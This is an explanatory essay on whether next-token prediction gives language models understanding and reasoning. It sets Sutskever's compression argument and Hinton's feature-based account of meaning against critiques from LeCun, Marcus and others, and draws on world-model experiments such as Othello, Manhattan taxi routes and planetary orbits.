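# Hinton and Sutskever on whether predicting the next word produces understanding and reasoning

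## Prediction: Sutskever's argument that predicting text requires a model of the world

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Researchers disagree about how much understanding this requires. Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton hold that a program cannot predict human writing very well without understanding much of what the writing is about. Yann LeCun, their most prominent critic, thinks that training on text produces a much more limited competence.

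Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until 2024. Hinton, who taught him at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the systems of simple adjustable units that engineers use to build language models. LeCun developed the type of neural network that first made computers good at reading images, and was chief AI scientist at Meta for years. Sutskever's argument about prediction comes first here because the rest of the dispute depends on it, including Hinton's account of word meaning and Sutskever's admission in 2025 that models generalize far worse than people.

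### How next-token prediction works

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text. At every position the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The training procedure then looks at the token that really came next and charges a penalty, the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Over a text of N tokens the average is

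$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is measured in bits. It is 1 bit for a token to which the model gave probability one half, zero for a token it gave probability one, and many bits for a token it gave a probability near zero. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the penalty shrinks slightly, and repeats this across the whole body of text. The model generates text autoregressively, which means it picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

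After pre-training, a model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then train it further on examples and on feedback about its answers. Sutskever explained the difference between the two stages to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, in March 2023. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) summarizes their conversation, and *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (Thompson, 2023) gives an edited transcript. Sutskever held that the second stage shapes how the network behaves and adds no new knowledge, so his argument about prediction concerns pre-training.

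### The argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it to Sutskever in March 2023 that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever's reply contains the whole argument, which breaks down into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Text has causes in the world. People write what they write because of their thoughts, feelings, ideas and habits.
2. The statistics of text reflect those causes.
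3. To compress the statistics well enough, a system has to represent the causes.
4. So a system that predicts the next token well enough understands "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

Sutskever also argued that such a system could guess what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if nobody like that appears in the data. He reasoned that a system that has worked out how people's characteristics produce their behavior could combine those characteristics in a new way, though he claimed this only "to a pretty decent degree". When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of ordinary people.

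Few people dispute the first premise. Sutskever's favorite illustration of the second is color. Networks trained only on text still place red closer to orange than to blue. In Thompson's transcript, he explains that visual information leaks into text slowly, but that this matters less to a model than to a person because a person hears about a billion words in a lifetime, while a model can train on trillions. The example shows that a model can learn some facts about the world from text, but not that it can learn facts people seldom write down or distinguish between causes that leave the same trace in writing.

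The argument depends most on the third premise. Sutskever had early evidence for it that predates the current kind of network. Researchers at OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found inside it a single unit that tracked whether the review was favorable, although nobody had labeled the reviews. He also stated the premise as a matter of degree, saying that the more accurate the prediction, the higher the fidelity of the representation. Experiments can test only this version, since no real model predicts perfectly.

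### Prediction as compression

Sutskever speaks of compressing and predicting as one thing, and in a precise sense they are. Let a sender and a receiver both run the same model. By a standard method called arithmetic coding, the sender can transmit each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gave it, so a text of N tokens takes about N × L bits. Halve the loss and the file shrinks by half. (The receiver needs a copy of the model too, and a complete accounting adds its size.)

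In August 2023, Sutskever presented a theory based on this at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, he chose the subject, an idea he had in 2016, because he could not discuss OpenAI's current work. The notes *Ilya Sutskever: An Observation on Generalization* explain that mathematical theory guarantees that a model trained on labeled examples will do well on new examples of the same kind if it fits its training data and has fewer degrees of freedom than training examples. Pre-training has no such guarantee, because developers optimize the model to predict text but want it to do other things, such as answer questions.

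Sutskever's answer was to imagine compressing two files together. Let X be the mass of raw text and Y the data for the task that matters. A good compressor C reuses in Y whatever patterns it found in X, so that

$$|C(X \text{ and } Y)| \le |C(X)| + |C(Y)|$$

and the gap between the two sides measures what the files share. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data, whose length mathematicians call the Kolmogorov complexity. No computable compressor can beat it by more than the length of the compressor's own program, plus a constant. No computer can carry out this ideal search either, and Sutskever treated large neural networks as an approximation to it. As a test outside language he cited iGPT, an OpenAI model of 2020 that predicted images pixel by pixel. The better it predicted pixels, the more useful its internal representations became for sorting pictures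 into categories it had never had labels for.

He conceded that the analogy has limits. The ideal compressor considers every possible program, whereas training changes one network step by step, and the order of the data affects what it learns. Even so, the theory gives a good reason why pre-training on text helps with other tasks. It doesn't settle whether the shared patterns are the causes of the text or only correlate with it.

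### The detective novel

Sutskever's best-known example illustrates the third premise. He used it in October 2022 on a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), and again with Huang. In the example, a long mystery stops on the last page, just as the detective is about to name the culprit, and the task is to predict the next word. To do that well, he argued, a system must have understood the plot, the clues and the characters. In the 2022 version, he said a very good system might only narrow the name down to two or three. He also said on the podcast that understanding is a "nebulous" concept, while anyone can measure how well a network guesses the next word.

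By this measure, if four suspects remain in the novel and a careless reader finds them equally likely, that reader's loss on the right name is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. A reader who has solved the case and gives the culprit a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −log₂ 0.9, about 0.15 bits. Solving the crime therefore reduces the loss by 1.85 bits. Averaged over many novels, the reduction would be nearer 1.4 bits, because a reader who is 90% sure is wrong one time in ten and then has a loss of almost 5 bits.

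That saving falls on one token in a book of perhaps 100,000. Averaged over the book, it lowers the loss by less than 0.00002 bits per token. Improving the prediction of 2,000 commas by a thousandth of a bit each would lower the loss slightly more. Training therefore gives the model a real but weak incentive to solve the crime. The incentive is somewhat stronger than the single token suggests, because keeping track of who was where and who knew what also helps to predict dialogue and plot, in this novel and in thousands of others. Still, a model could have an excellent average loss and be bad at working out who committed the crime.

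A model could also beat one in four without any detective work. Mystery writers like to make the culprit a suspect whom the reader has overlooked, and a model that learned this habit would name the culprit more often than chance without learning anything about this particular murder. It would only have learned something true about novelists.

### Right probabilities and right mechanism

The general problem has a simple mathematical form. If P is the true distribution of text and Q the model's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

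$$\text{expected loss} = H(P) + D(P \,\|\, Q)$$

The first part, the entropy of the text, is uncertainty that no predictor can remove. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they agree on every text that can occur. The lowest possible loss therefore requires the right probabilities, but it doesn't determine how the model computes them or what it predicts in situations that never occur in the data.

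Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proved something close to Sutskever's third premise for worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. If a model allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence, then it allows exactly the legal sequences, and in that sense it has recovered the rules. But they also showed that a model can predict almost perfectly without coming close to recovering the rules. Their example is a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that represents nothing about the game and always gives each column a one in seven chance will propose a legal move in more than 99% of positions. If the players move at random, its log loss is also near the minimum.

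To find out whether real networks take such shortcuts, researchers can train one on a world whose rules they know.

### Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) gave the third premise its first strong support. The researchers trained a small GPT-type network on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. The network received each game only as a list of squares, each represented by one of 60 arbitrary tokens, and was not given the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, the researchers retrained the network after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. When they tested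 it on games with any of the four openings, its error rate was 0.02%.

Next they examined the network's internal activity with probes, which are small separate classifiers that try to read a given fact from that activity. At the best layer, a probe could tell whether each square was empty, black or white with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. The error of a simpler, linear probe never fell below 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced this to the labels. They found that a linear probe works if it classifies discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

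A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. So Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity until the probe's output indicated a disc of the other color on one square. The network's predicted moves then shifted toward those legal on the altered board. Training on prediction alone had produced a representation of the unseen board, and that representation affected which moves the network predicted.

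### Taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment gave evidence against Sutskever's argument. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a string of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

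The researchers then ran a stricter test, which they call sequence compression. It checks whether a network allows the same next moves after any two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The shortest-route network did so in about 10% of cases and the random-walk network in about half. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. They also tested detours by replacing some turns with a random legal one. Replacing just 1% of turns cut the shortest-route network's valid trips from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut them to 8%.

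For two years this was among the best evidence against the third premise. In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas questioned it in *World Modeling in Transformers* by examining the networks' internal activity. They found an accurate map in the random-walk network. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from its internal activity with at least 90% accuracy, and they could usually recover the next intersection from the current one and a turn. When they changed the taxi's position in the network's internal activity to a different intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new intersection.

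The network's errors came from losing track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections in a small space, so their representations overlap. When it is far from the destination late in a long ride, a combination almost absent from training, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can exceed it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. With detours, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so more than a quarter of those rides still failed.

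The other two networks got no such reprieve, as the two sets of results show side by side:

| Training routes | Tokens | Sequence compression (Vafa and colleagues) | Valid trips with 10% random detours (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections identified (Beckmann and colleagues) | Next intersection recovered (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
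| Shortest, altered distances | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

All three networks were trained to predict the next turn, and all three nearly always chose a legal one, but only the network trained on random walks learned the map. The quantity of data also differed, but the second network had fourteen times as much as the first and did no better, which suggests that variety matters more. Random walks take every street in every combination, so a network that relied on rules of thumb instead of a map would keep incurring higher loss. On direct routes, it could rely on them without that penalty.

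The training objective and the shape of the network also have some effect. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that adding layers helped greatly on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped. They also trained networks to predict their own next internal state along with the next token. Beckmann and colleagues examined a network trained this way and recovered the next intersection 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.9% for a network of the same size with ordinary training.

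It is hard to say where human writing falls on this scale. People write with a purpose, as drivers take direct routes, but they write about an enormous range of situations. Vafa and colleagues tested language models on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further statements were possible. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It does show that a model trained on text can solve such puzzles without having a consistent picture of the situation.

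### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler's account of the planets is the classic case of good prediction without a mechanism. He described their orbits as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, and the same law covered falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens) to predict planets' positions, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

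They then trained the network a little further on a small sample of the true gravitational forces and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, though a network that already represented masses, distances and velocities should have done this easily. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. A simple method with access to the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time.

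They also gave the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were bad, although any of the three models could have recited Newton's law. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

The main result is sound, but it is weaker evidence against Sutskever than it seems. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit is an exact ellipse. Kepler's geometry is then enough for perfect prediction, and learning about forces would not reduce the network's loss any further.

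Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, confirmed this with a simplified version of the task. They found that the original design had cut each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the network never fully learned which tokens were neighbors in space. They used continuous coordinates instead, added some noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two, it represented the forces better than the ellipse, and the R² for the forces rose to about 0.999. One would expect this, because two successive positions give a planet's speed and direction but not its whole orbit, and predicting the next position then also requires the acceleration due to gravity.

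The Keplerian network made better predictions, so in this case lower loss went with the shallower account of the world. A restriction that the researchers imposed brought out Newton's account. A defender of Sutskever can fairly reply that an ellipse is also a correct model of the world. This reply saves a modest form of the third premise, in which a good predictor represents whatever structure helps it predict its data.

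This gives less support to Sutskever's further claim, that a model could predict what a person wiser than anyone in its data would do. Liu and colleagues suspect, though they did not test it, that only a Newtonian model would handle cases far outside its training data. A network that had learned about people as Kepler learned about planets, by fitting curves to their behavior, could predict the people it had read about very well. To predict someone far wiser, it would have to extrapolate, and its training would never have corrected errors in that extrapolation because the data included no such person.

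## Understanding: Hinton's case that language models know what they are saying

Sutskever's argument is about what a system has to represent to predict text well. Hinton makes a more specific claim. He holds that language models represent words in a particular way, that people do much the same, and that understanding language consists of representing words this way.

*Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities* (Buntz, 2024) reports Hinton's most explicit definition of understanding, from a keynote in Las Vegas. Hinton said "That is understanding" of the process in which a model converts words into features, the features interact, and the result predicts the features of the next word.

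A feature is a property that a word's meaning can have to some degree. Hinton's examples for "cat", which he gave Yascha Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, included being animate, hairy and about the size of a breadbox. A feature vector is a list of numbers for such properties, and the numbers change with the surrounding words. On its own, "bank" has some features of a riverside and some of a business, but the business features dominate when it appears next to "loan".

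Hinton's meaning of "understanding" differs from what many people mean by the word. In his sense, a system that had memorized every answer it would ever need would not understand anything, but a system could understand without being conscious and without ever having seen or touched the things it writes about.

### The family-tree network

The idea goes back to a small network that Hinton built in 1985, when there were two rival theories of word meaning. Psychologists had treated a word's meaning as a set of features since the 1930s, which explains why "lion" and "tiger" seem alike. Researchers in symbolic AI, who tried to build intelligence out of logical rules, thought a word's meaning lay in its relations to other words. Hinton proposed that a network could learn the features from the relations.

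Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, tested this on two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people and the same shape. He used 12 relations: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Each fact consisted of a name, a relation and everyone who fitted. Given "Colin" and "aunt", for example, the network had to name both of Colin's aunts. There were 104 facts, out of 288 possible name-relation pairs, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Kinship* (1990).

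The network had 24 input units for people and 12 for relations, and each question switched on one person unit and one relation unit. The input therefore did not show which people were alike. Colin's unit was no more like his sister's than like an Italian grandfather's. The 24 person units fed into six units, so the network could not give each person a separate unit there. The 12 relation units fed into another six. Both groups of six fed into a central layer of 12, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person.

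Hinton trained the network on 100 facts and held back four. His training method, back-propagation, compares the network's output with the right answer and calculates, for every connection at once, whether strengthening it slightly would reduce the error. After 1,500 passes through the 100 facts, the network answered all of them correctly.

Hinton then looked at what the six person units had learned. One mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same representation as their Italian counterpart. Another unit tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another tracked the branch of the family. Nobody had given the network any of these categories. None of the six tracked the person's sex, probably because it would not have helped. Anyone's aunt is a woman, so the relation alone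 determines the sex of the answer. One of the relation units did track the sex of the answer.

Features like these let a network store rules instead of separate facts. In Hinton's example, if the person is old and the relation requires two people of the same age, a unit becomes active and activates "old" in the answer. He called this a micro-inference. One such rule helps with many facts, including some the network has never seen.

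Hinton trained the network twice from different random starting points. It got all four held-out facts right the first time and three the second. An answer counted as right only if all 24 output units were on the correct side of 0.5. Remembering which names went together would have made the results worse, because each person in the test had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct one. Still, two attempts at the same four questions are a small test, and the network generalizes poorly when many more facts are missing.

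In 1986 Hinton did not say that the network understood anything. He suggested describing a unit by listing the people for whom it was active, to avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network really understood what "old" means. He had good reason to be careful, because nothing in the data connects the generation unit with age. The same 104 facts could describe 24 other things with the same pattern of relations, and the network would learn the same features.

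In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, Rothman (2023) describes a similar objection that skeptics make to large models. They say that people learn from experience, while these systems process information about a world they don't really inhabit. Hinton replied to Rothman that an animal builds its body from food, but it would be misleading to call the body a collection of bits of other animals. This analogy explains how a model could become something quite different from its training text, but not how its words come to refer to anything. A better reply is that ordinary text constrains meaning far more tightly than 104 facts do, as in Sutskever's example of colors, and that many current models also train on images. Hinton does think contact with the world would help models learn, but he doesn't treat it as a condition of understanding. According to the University of Toronto's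 *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he said in October 2023 that models could learn much faster if they manipulated physical things.

### From family trees to Lego blocks

Hinton regards today's language models as descendants of this network. Like it, they turn words into feature vectors and learn the features from errors in prediction. The 1986 network, however, named everyone who fitted instead of giving probabilities for the next token. It also gave each name the same features whatever the relation. Hinton pointed out in a footnote that this would not work for real language, because a word like "bank" is ambiguous and only the rest of the phrase can settle its meaning. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in 2017. It deals with ambiguity by repeatedly adjusting each word's vector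 based on the others.

Hinton explains understanding by comparing words to Lego blocks. In a lecture in Hobart, Australia, summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he described flexible blocks with thousands of dimensions instead of three, each with hands on long arms and gloves stuck to it. Understanding a sentence means bending the blocks until the hands of some words fit the gloves of others. In TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of a similar talk, the words "shake hands", and the structure they form is the understanding.

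The hands and gloves correspond roughly to a calculation called attention. From each word's vector the network computes a query q (the hand) and a key k (the glove), and the fit between word i's query and word j's key determines how much word j affects word i:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key. The network takes a mixture of information from the other words, weighted by these numbers, and adds it to word i's vector. It does this again in each layer.

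Hinton's example in Hobart was the sentence "She scrummed him with the frying pan." Few people have seen "scrummed" used this way, but the surrounding words make clear at once that she probably hit him. The Lego picture is simplified, because in an autoregressive model a word's vector can draw only on earlier words. "Frying pan" therefore cannot change the vector for "scrummed", and the vectors of the later words have to carry the combined meaning.

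Buntz quotes Hinton as saying that he introduced the 1985 model as a theory of how people learn what words mean, not as a technology. Hinton uses the model to argue against Noam Chomsky, the linguist who held that people are born with much of their knowledge of grammar. Language models start with no such knowledge. In a 2018 lecture that Wright (2026) quotes in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Hinton said of one such system, "It's actually got lots of linguistic knowledge, but it wasn't put in by people."

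Language models show that a system can learn grammar without innate rules, but they learn from far more language than a child hears, so it doesn't follow that children learn the same way. The 1986 paper called back-propagation highly implausible as a model of learning in the brain, and Hinton told Mounk that it is "a huge open question" how similar the two kinds of learning are. His claim that models understand as people do is therefore easier to defend if it is about how both represent meanings rather than how both learn them.

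### "Glorified autocomplete"

Critics often call language models glorified autocomplete. Hinton's reply has the following steps:

1. Old-fashioned autocomplete predicted from stored word sequences. After "fish and" it suggested "chips" because "fish and chips" was common in its table.
2. Language models store no word sequences. They predict from the features of words and the way those features interact.
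3. To predict the next word really well, a system has to understand what people have said.
4. So training a system to predict really well forces it to understand.

The contrast with a table of phrases is sound. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens, but even a very large training text contains only trillions of tokens. Most long phrases people write are not in any table, so a good predictor has to treat new phrases as similar to old ones, which feature vectors make possible.

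The claim that models store no text is less secure. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, attacked it in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument* after Hinton mocked him in a lecture for supposedly believing that models paste together text from the web. Marcus replied that he had used "pastiche" as an analogy and knew that networks do not literally keep their training texts, but he pointed out that they can sometimes reproduce them. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, *The New York Times* presented a hundred examples of ChatGPT continuing a short prompt with long stretches of the newspaper's articles.

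Marcus is right about this, since text can be recovered from a compressed file even though the file contains no readable sentences. Connection strengths can hold both memorized passages and general rules, so the absence of a stored table does not show that a particular answer came from understanding. But Marcus's examples don't show that models work mainly by memory. The way to tell understanding from memory is to test a system on something it cannot have memorized, as Hinton did with his four held-out facts.

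### Whether good prediction requires understanding

Hinton's favorite example for the third step is a question followed by its answer. Suppose a text reads "Ann is older than Bob. Which of them is younger?" The next word should be "Bob", but it would be "Ann" if the names in the first sentence were swapped. To get both right, a system has to use what the question means, because it can't do so by counting which words tend to follow "younger".

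In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that he often does something like autocomplete himself in research meetings. A colleague's problem reminds him of an earlier one, and he responds with whatever comes to mind. This is often useful, but it feels quite different from stopping to work something out step by step. If people can give good responses without thinking hard, then training a system to give good responses need not force it to understand. His colleague Bob Carpenter answered in the comments that Gelman's quick associations draw on years of careful reasoning, and that even a chatbot has to keep track of who did what to whom to reply sensibly.

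Gelman's objection works if understanding includes careful reasoning, but Hinton's definition does not include it. He thinks intuition comes first and reasoning is built on top, and by his definition Gelman's quick replies involve understanding too. Gelman also says he has to stop and think at the difficult points, which fits Hinton's claim about *really* good prediction. But difficult points are rare, so a system could do well on average without that kind of thinking, as with the detective novel.

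Another commenter on Gelman's post asked how Hinton knows that understanding is the only way to predict well. The answer depends on what he means by understanding. Under his own definition, the third step means that a system can predict really well only by turning words into features and using their interactions. A transformer does this by design, so even a poorly trained one would count as understanding unless Hinton adds a standard for how well the features must fit together. His definition in Hobart partly does so by requiring the feature vectors to be "mutually compatible". Whether this is the only way to predict well is still an empirical question. The evidence that it is the only way is decent, since phrase tables predict much worse and no rival method has matched neural networks, though this does not prove that none could.

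In the everyday sense, someone who understands a sentence can explain it, say what follows from it and notice when something contradicts it. No definition guarantees that a good predictor can do these things, so the third step becomes a factual claim, and it is false for some kinds of data. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the shortest taxi routes in Manhattan, and it predicted turns almost perfectly without learning a usable map of the streets.

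For language, Hinton needs evidence of what models do with new sentences. He has long treated explaining a joke as a test of understanding, and Rothman describes him trying this on ChatGPT in 2023. Hinton wrote "Fox News is an oxy moron." ChatGPT answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. He also asked GPT-4, which had no access to the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. Hinton's explanation is that a network with limited connections has to store what different subjects have in common, as the family-tree network did when it used the same units for the English and the Italians.

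Both answers show some understanding in the everyday sense, though ChatGPT needed a hint for the second half of the joke, and GPT-4's training data may have included similar comparisons. These answers support Hinton's case better than his definition of understanding does. The definition makes his conclusion true almost automatically, so a skeptic who defines understanding differently has no reason to accept that conclusion.

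### Invented facts

Hinton argues that language models can understand what they are saying even though they sometimes state falsehoods fluently and in detail. Many people take these falsehoods as proof that the models don't understand, but Hinton replies that people make things up too. He prefers the psychologists' term "confabulation", and argues that human memory builds a plausible account from connection strengths, as a language model does, rather than retrieving a stored record. His example is John Dean, a White House lawyer who testified about the Watergate scandal without knowing that President Nixon had taped the conversations. By Hinton's account, Dean sincerely described meetings that never took place. Nobody concludes from this that Dean did not understand English or politics, so invented facts cannot by themselves show that a model lacks understanding.

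Marcus answers that models' errors differ in kind from people's. ChatGPT once stated that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. He suspects that it had confused him with Gary Oswalt, the illustrator of a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. He writes that people rarely invent things like this wholesale, apart from those with certain disorders. He adds that similar errors can have different causes, so the fact that people misremember does not show that models work as people do.

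This last point makes Dean's testimony poor evidence for Hinton's claim that human memory and language models share a mechanism. The testimony can still show that confabulation and understanding are compatible, whatever the mechanism. The chicken error also fits Hinton's theory reasonably well. If Marcus's guess is right, the model confused two people who share a first name. The family-tree network had a mild version of the same fault. On all four test facts, it slightly activated the person in the corresponding position in the other family, because the shared features that let it generalize also led it toward the wrong person.

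Marcus accepts that one might credit language models with "some shallow level of understanding", but he denies that they have deep understanding, which he thinks requires explicit ways of representing time, space, causality, objects and people, along with the means to reason about them. He blames the models' unreliability on this lack of deep understanding. His position considerably narrows the disagreement with Hinton, whose definition does not distinguish shallow from deep understanding. A model could meet that definition and still give the inconsistent answers that Vafa and colleagues got from GPT-4 about people in chairs. Marcus's examples come from early versions of ChatGPT, which much stronger models have replaced. The examples of the chicken and John Dean can't settle how deeply current models understand, because that depends on how well they reason.

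### Understanding and consciousness, 2023 to 2026

Hinton's view of understanding has hardly changed since 2023, while his statements about consciousness have become bolder. *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), the abstract of a July keynote, lists as separate topics whether language models understand what they are saying and whether they have subjective experience. That October, in a University of Toronto lecture, he said that they do understand and suggested that they may have subjective experience. Shalev Lifshitz, a student who debated with him whether models understand, said afterwards that it depended on the definition of understanding. In June 2025, in the abstract printed with the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton called large language models "by far the best model we have of how people understand language". Later that month he said in Toronto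 that they were "quite close" to humans in consciousness. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) reports that Hinton's former student Nick Frosst replied that they were "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". In Hobart in January 2026, Hinton said models understand "pretty much the same way we do".

In June 2026 news outlets reported that Hinton considers chatbots conscious, based on his interview with Alex Kantrowitz on the *Big Technology Podcast*. "I believe they're already conscious," Hinton said (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*). He argued that researchers describe chatbots as "aware" that they are being tested, and that in ordinary speech "aware" means conscious. He also rejects the idea of the mind as an inner theater that only its owner can see, and says he seldom raises the subject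 because it puts people off his warnings about safety (Osmar, 2026, *I Believe They're Already Conscious*). Critics reply that a model can detect a test without experiencing anything, and the writer Ted Chiang compared belief in a conscious chatbot to being fooled by a convincing deepfake. Hinton repeated his claim to *The Daily Telegraph* in October. A Chinese report on that interview, IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿再抛悲观论* (2026), adds that LeCun regards AI consciousness as an illusion. Hinton's argument from the word "aware" is weak, because people also use the word for systems that merely detect something, and the researchers may have meant only that.

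Hinton's case for understanding doesn't depend on the claim about consciousness. He defines understanding in terms of words, features and prediction, and his evidence is what models can predict, explain and get wrong. Someone could accept this whole case and still agree with Chiang that chatbots experience nothing. Marcus, in turn, could say that chatbots understand very little even if they turned out to be conscious.

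## Reasoning: Hinton's evidence and LeCun's objections

Reasoning means reaching a conclusion through steps that depend on one another. Planning means choosing actions by predicting their results. Both differ from recalling a familiar answer, but the answer alone may not show which process produced it. A student who has memorized that 17 × 24 is 408 writes the same number as one who works it out, and only a new multiplication would distinguish them. The same problem affects almost every claim that language models reason, because they were trained on far more answers than any student has read.

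### The paint riddle

Hinton's best-known evidence is a puzzle he typed into GPT-4 on the American program *60 Minutes* in October 2023. In the puzzle, the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. He asked what he should do if he wanted all the rooms to be white in two years. According to CBS News's *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), GPT-4 told him to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, which would fade before the deadline. It added that painting the yellow rooms would waste resources and that the color might be off when the yellow faded. Hinton exclaimed that he hadn't even thought of that.

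The puzzle takes several steps to solve. The solver has to compare a year's fading with a two-year deadline, conclude that the yellow rooms need no repainting, and notice that the blue ones won't fade. It is also a small planning problem, because the right action depends on what color each room will become. Hinton said the model "definitely understands", and that in five years it might well reason better than people.

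But GPT-4 could have given the right answer without taking those steps. It may have seen similar puzzles in training. It could also have used a shortcut, because blue is the only color that the puzzle doesn't connect with white, and a system that ignored the dates would probably still pick the blue rooms. A better test would vary the puzzle, since a system that reasons should get most of the variants right. For example, if yellow takes three years to fade, the yellow rooms need painting too, and if blue also fades to white within a year, no rooms need painting.

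Hinton later found a riddle that GPT-4 failed. Sally has three brothers, and each of them has two sisters. How many sisters does Sally have? The answer is one, because Sally is one of the two. Business Today's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says he trusts OpenAI's GPT-4 chatbot* (2025) quotes him admitting that he tends to believe what the model tells him, even though he should probably be suspicious. The two riddles are about equally short, and anyone who had tried only one of them would have misjudged how reliable GPT-4 was.

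### The exchange of November 2023

Hinton had already connected this question with the danger of AI taking over. Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023) quotes an interview in which Harry Lambert of the *New Statesman* asked him for the strongest argument against his own view. Hinton mentioned that LeCun thought the idea was rubbish, and said the answer depended entirely on whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying. He rejected LeCun's belief that a system has to act on the world to understand it, saying this would be "awfully tough on astrophysicists", since they can't act on black holes.

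The two men argued about this on X that autumn. On 23 October, LeCun (2023) wrote that autoregressive language models have "very limited reasoning and planning abilities" and that making them larger and training them on more data would not fix this. A dataset on Hugging Face preserves many of his posts from the following weeks. In one he warned people not to confuse "approximate retrieval" with reasoning. In another he complained that models trained on text that would take a person 20,000 years to read still missed the fact that identity works in both directions, so that B equals A whenever A equals B.

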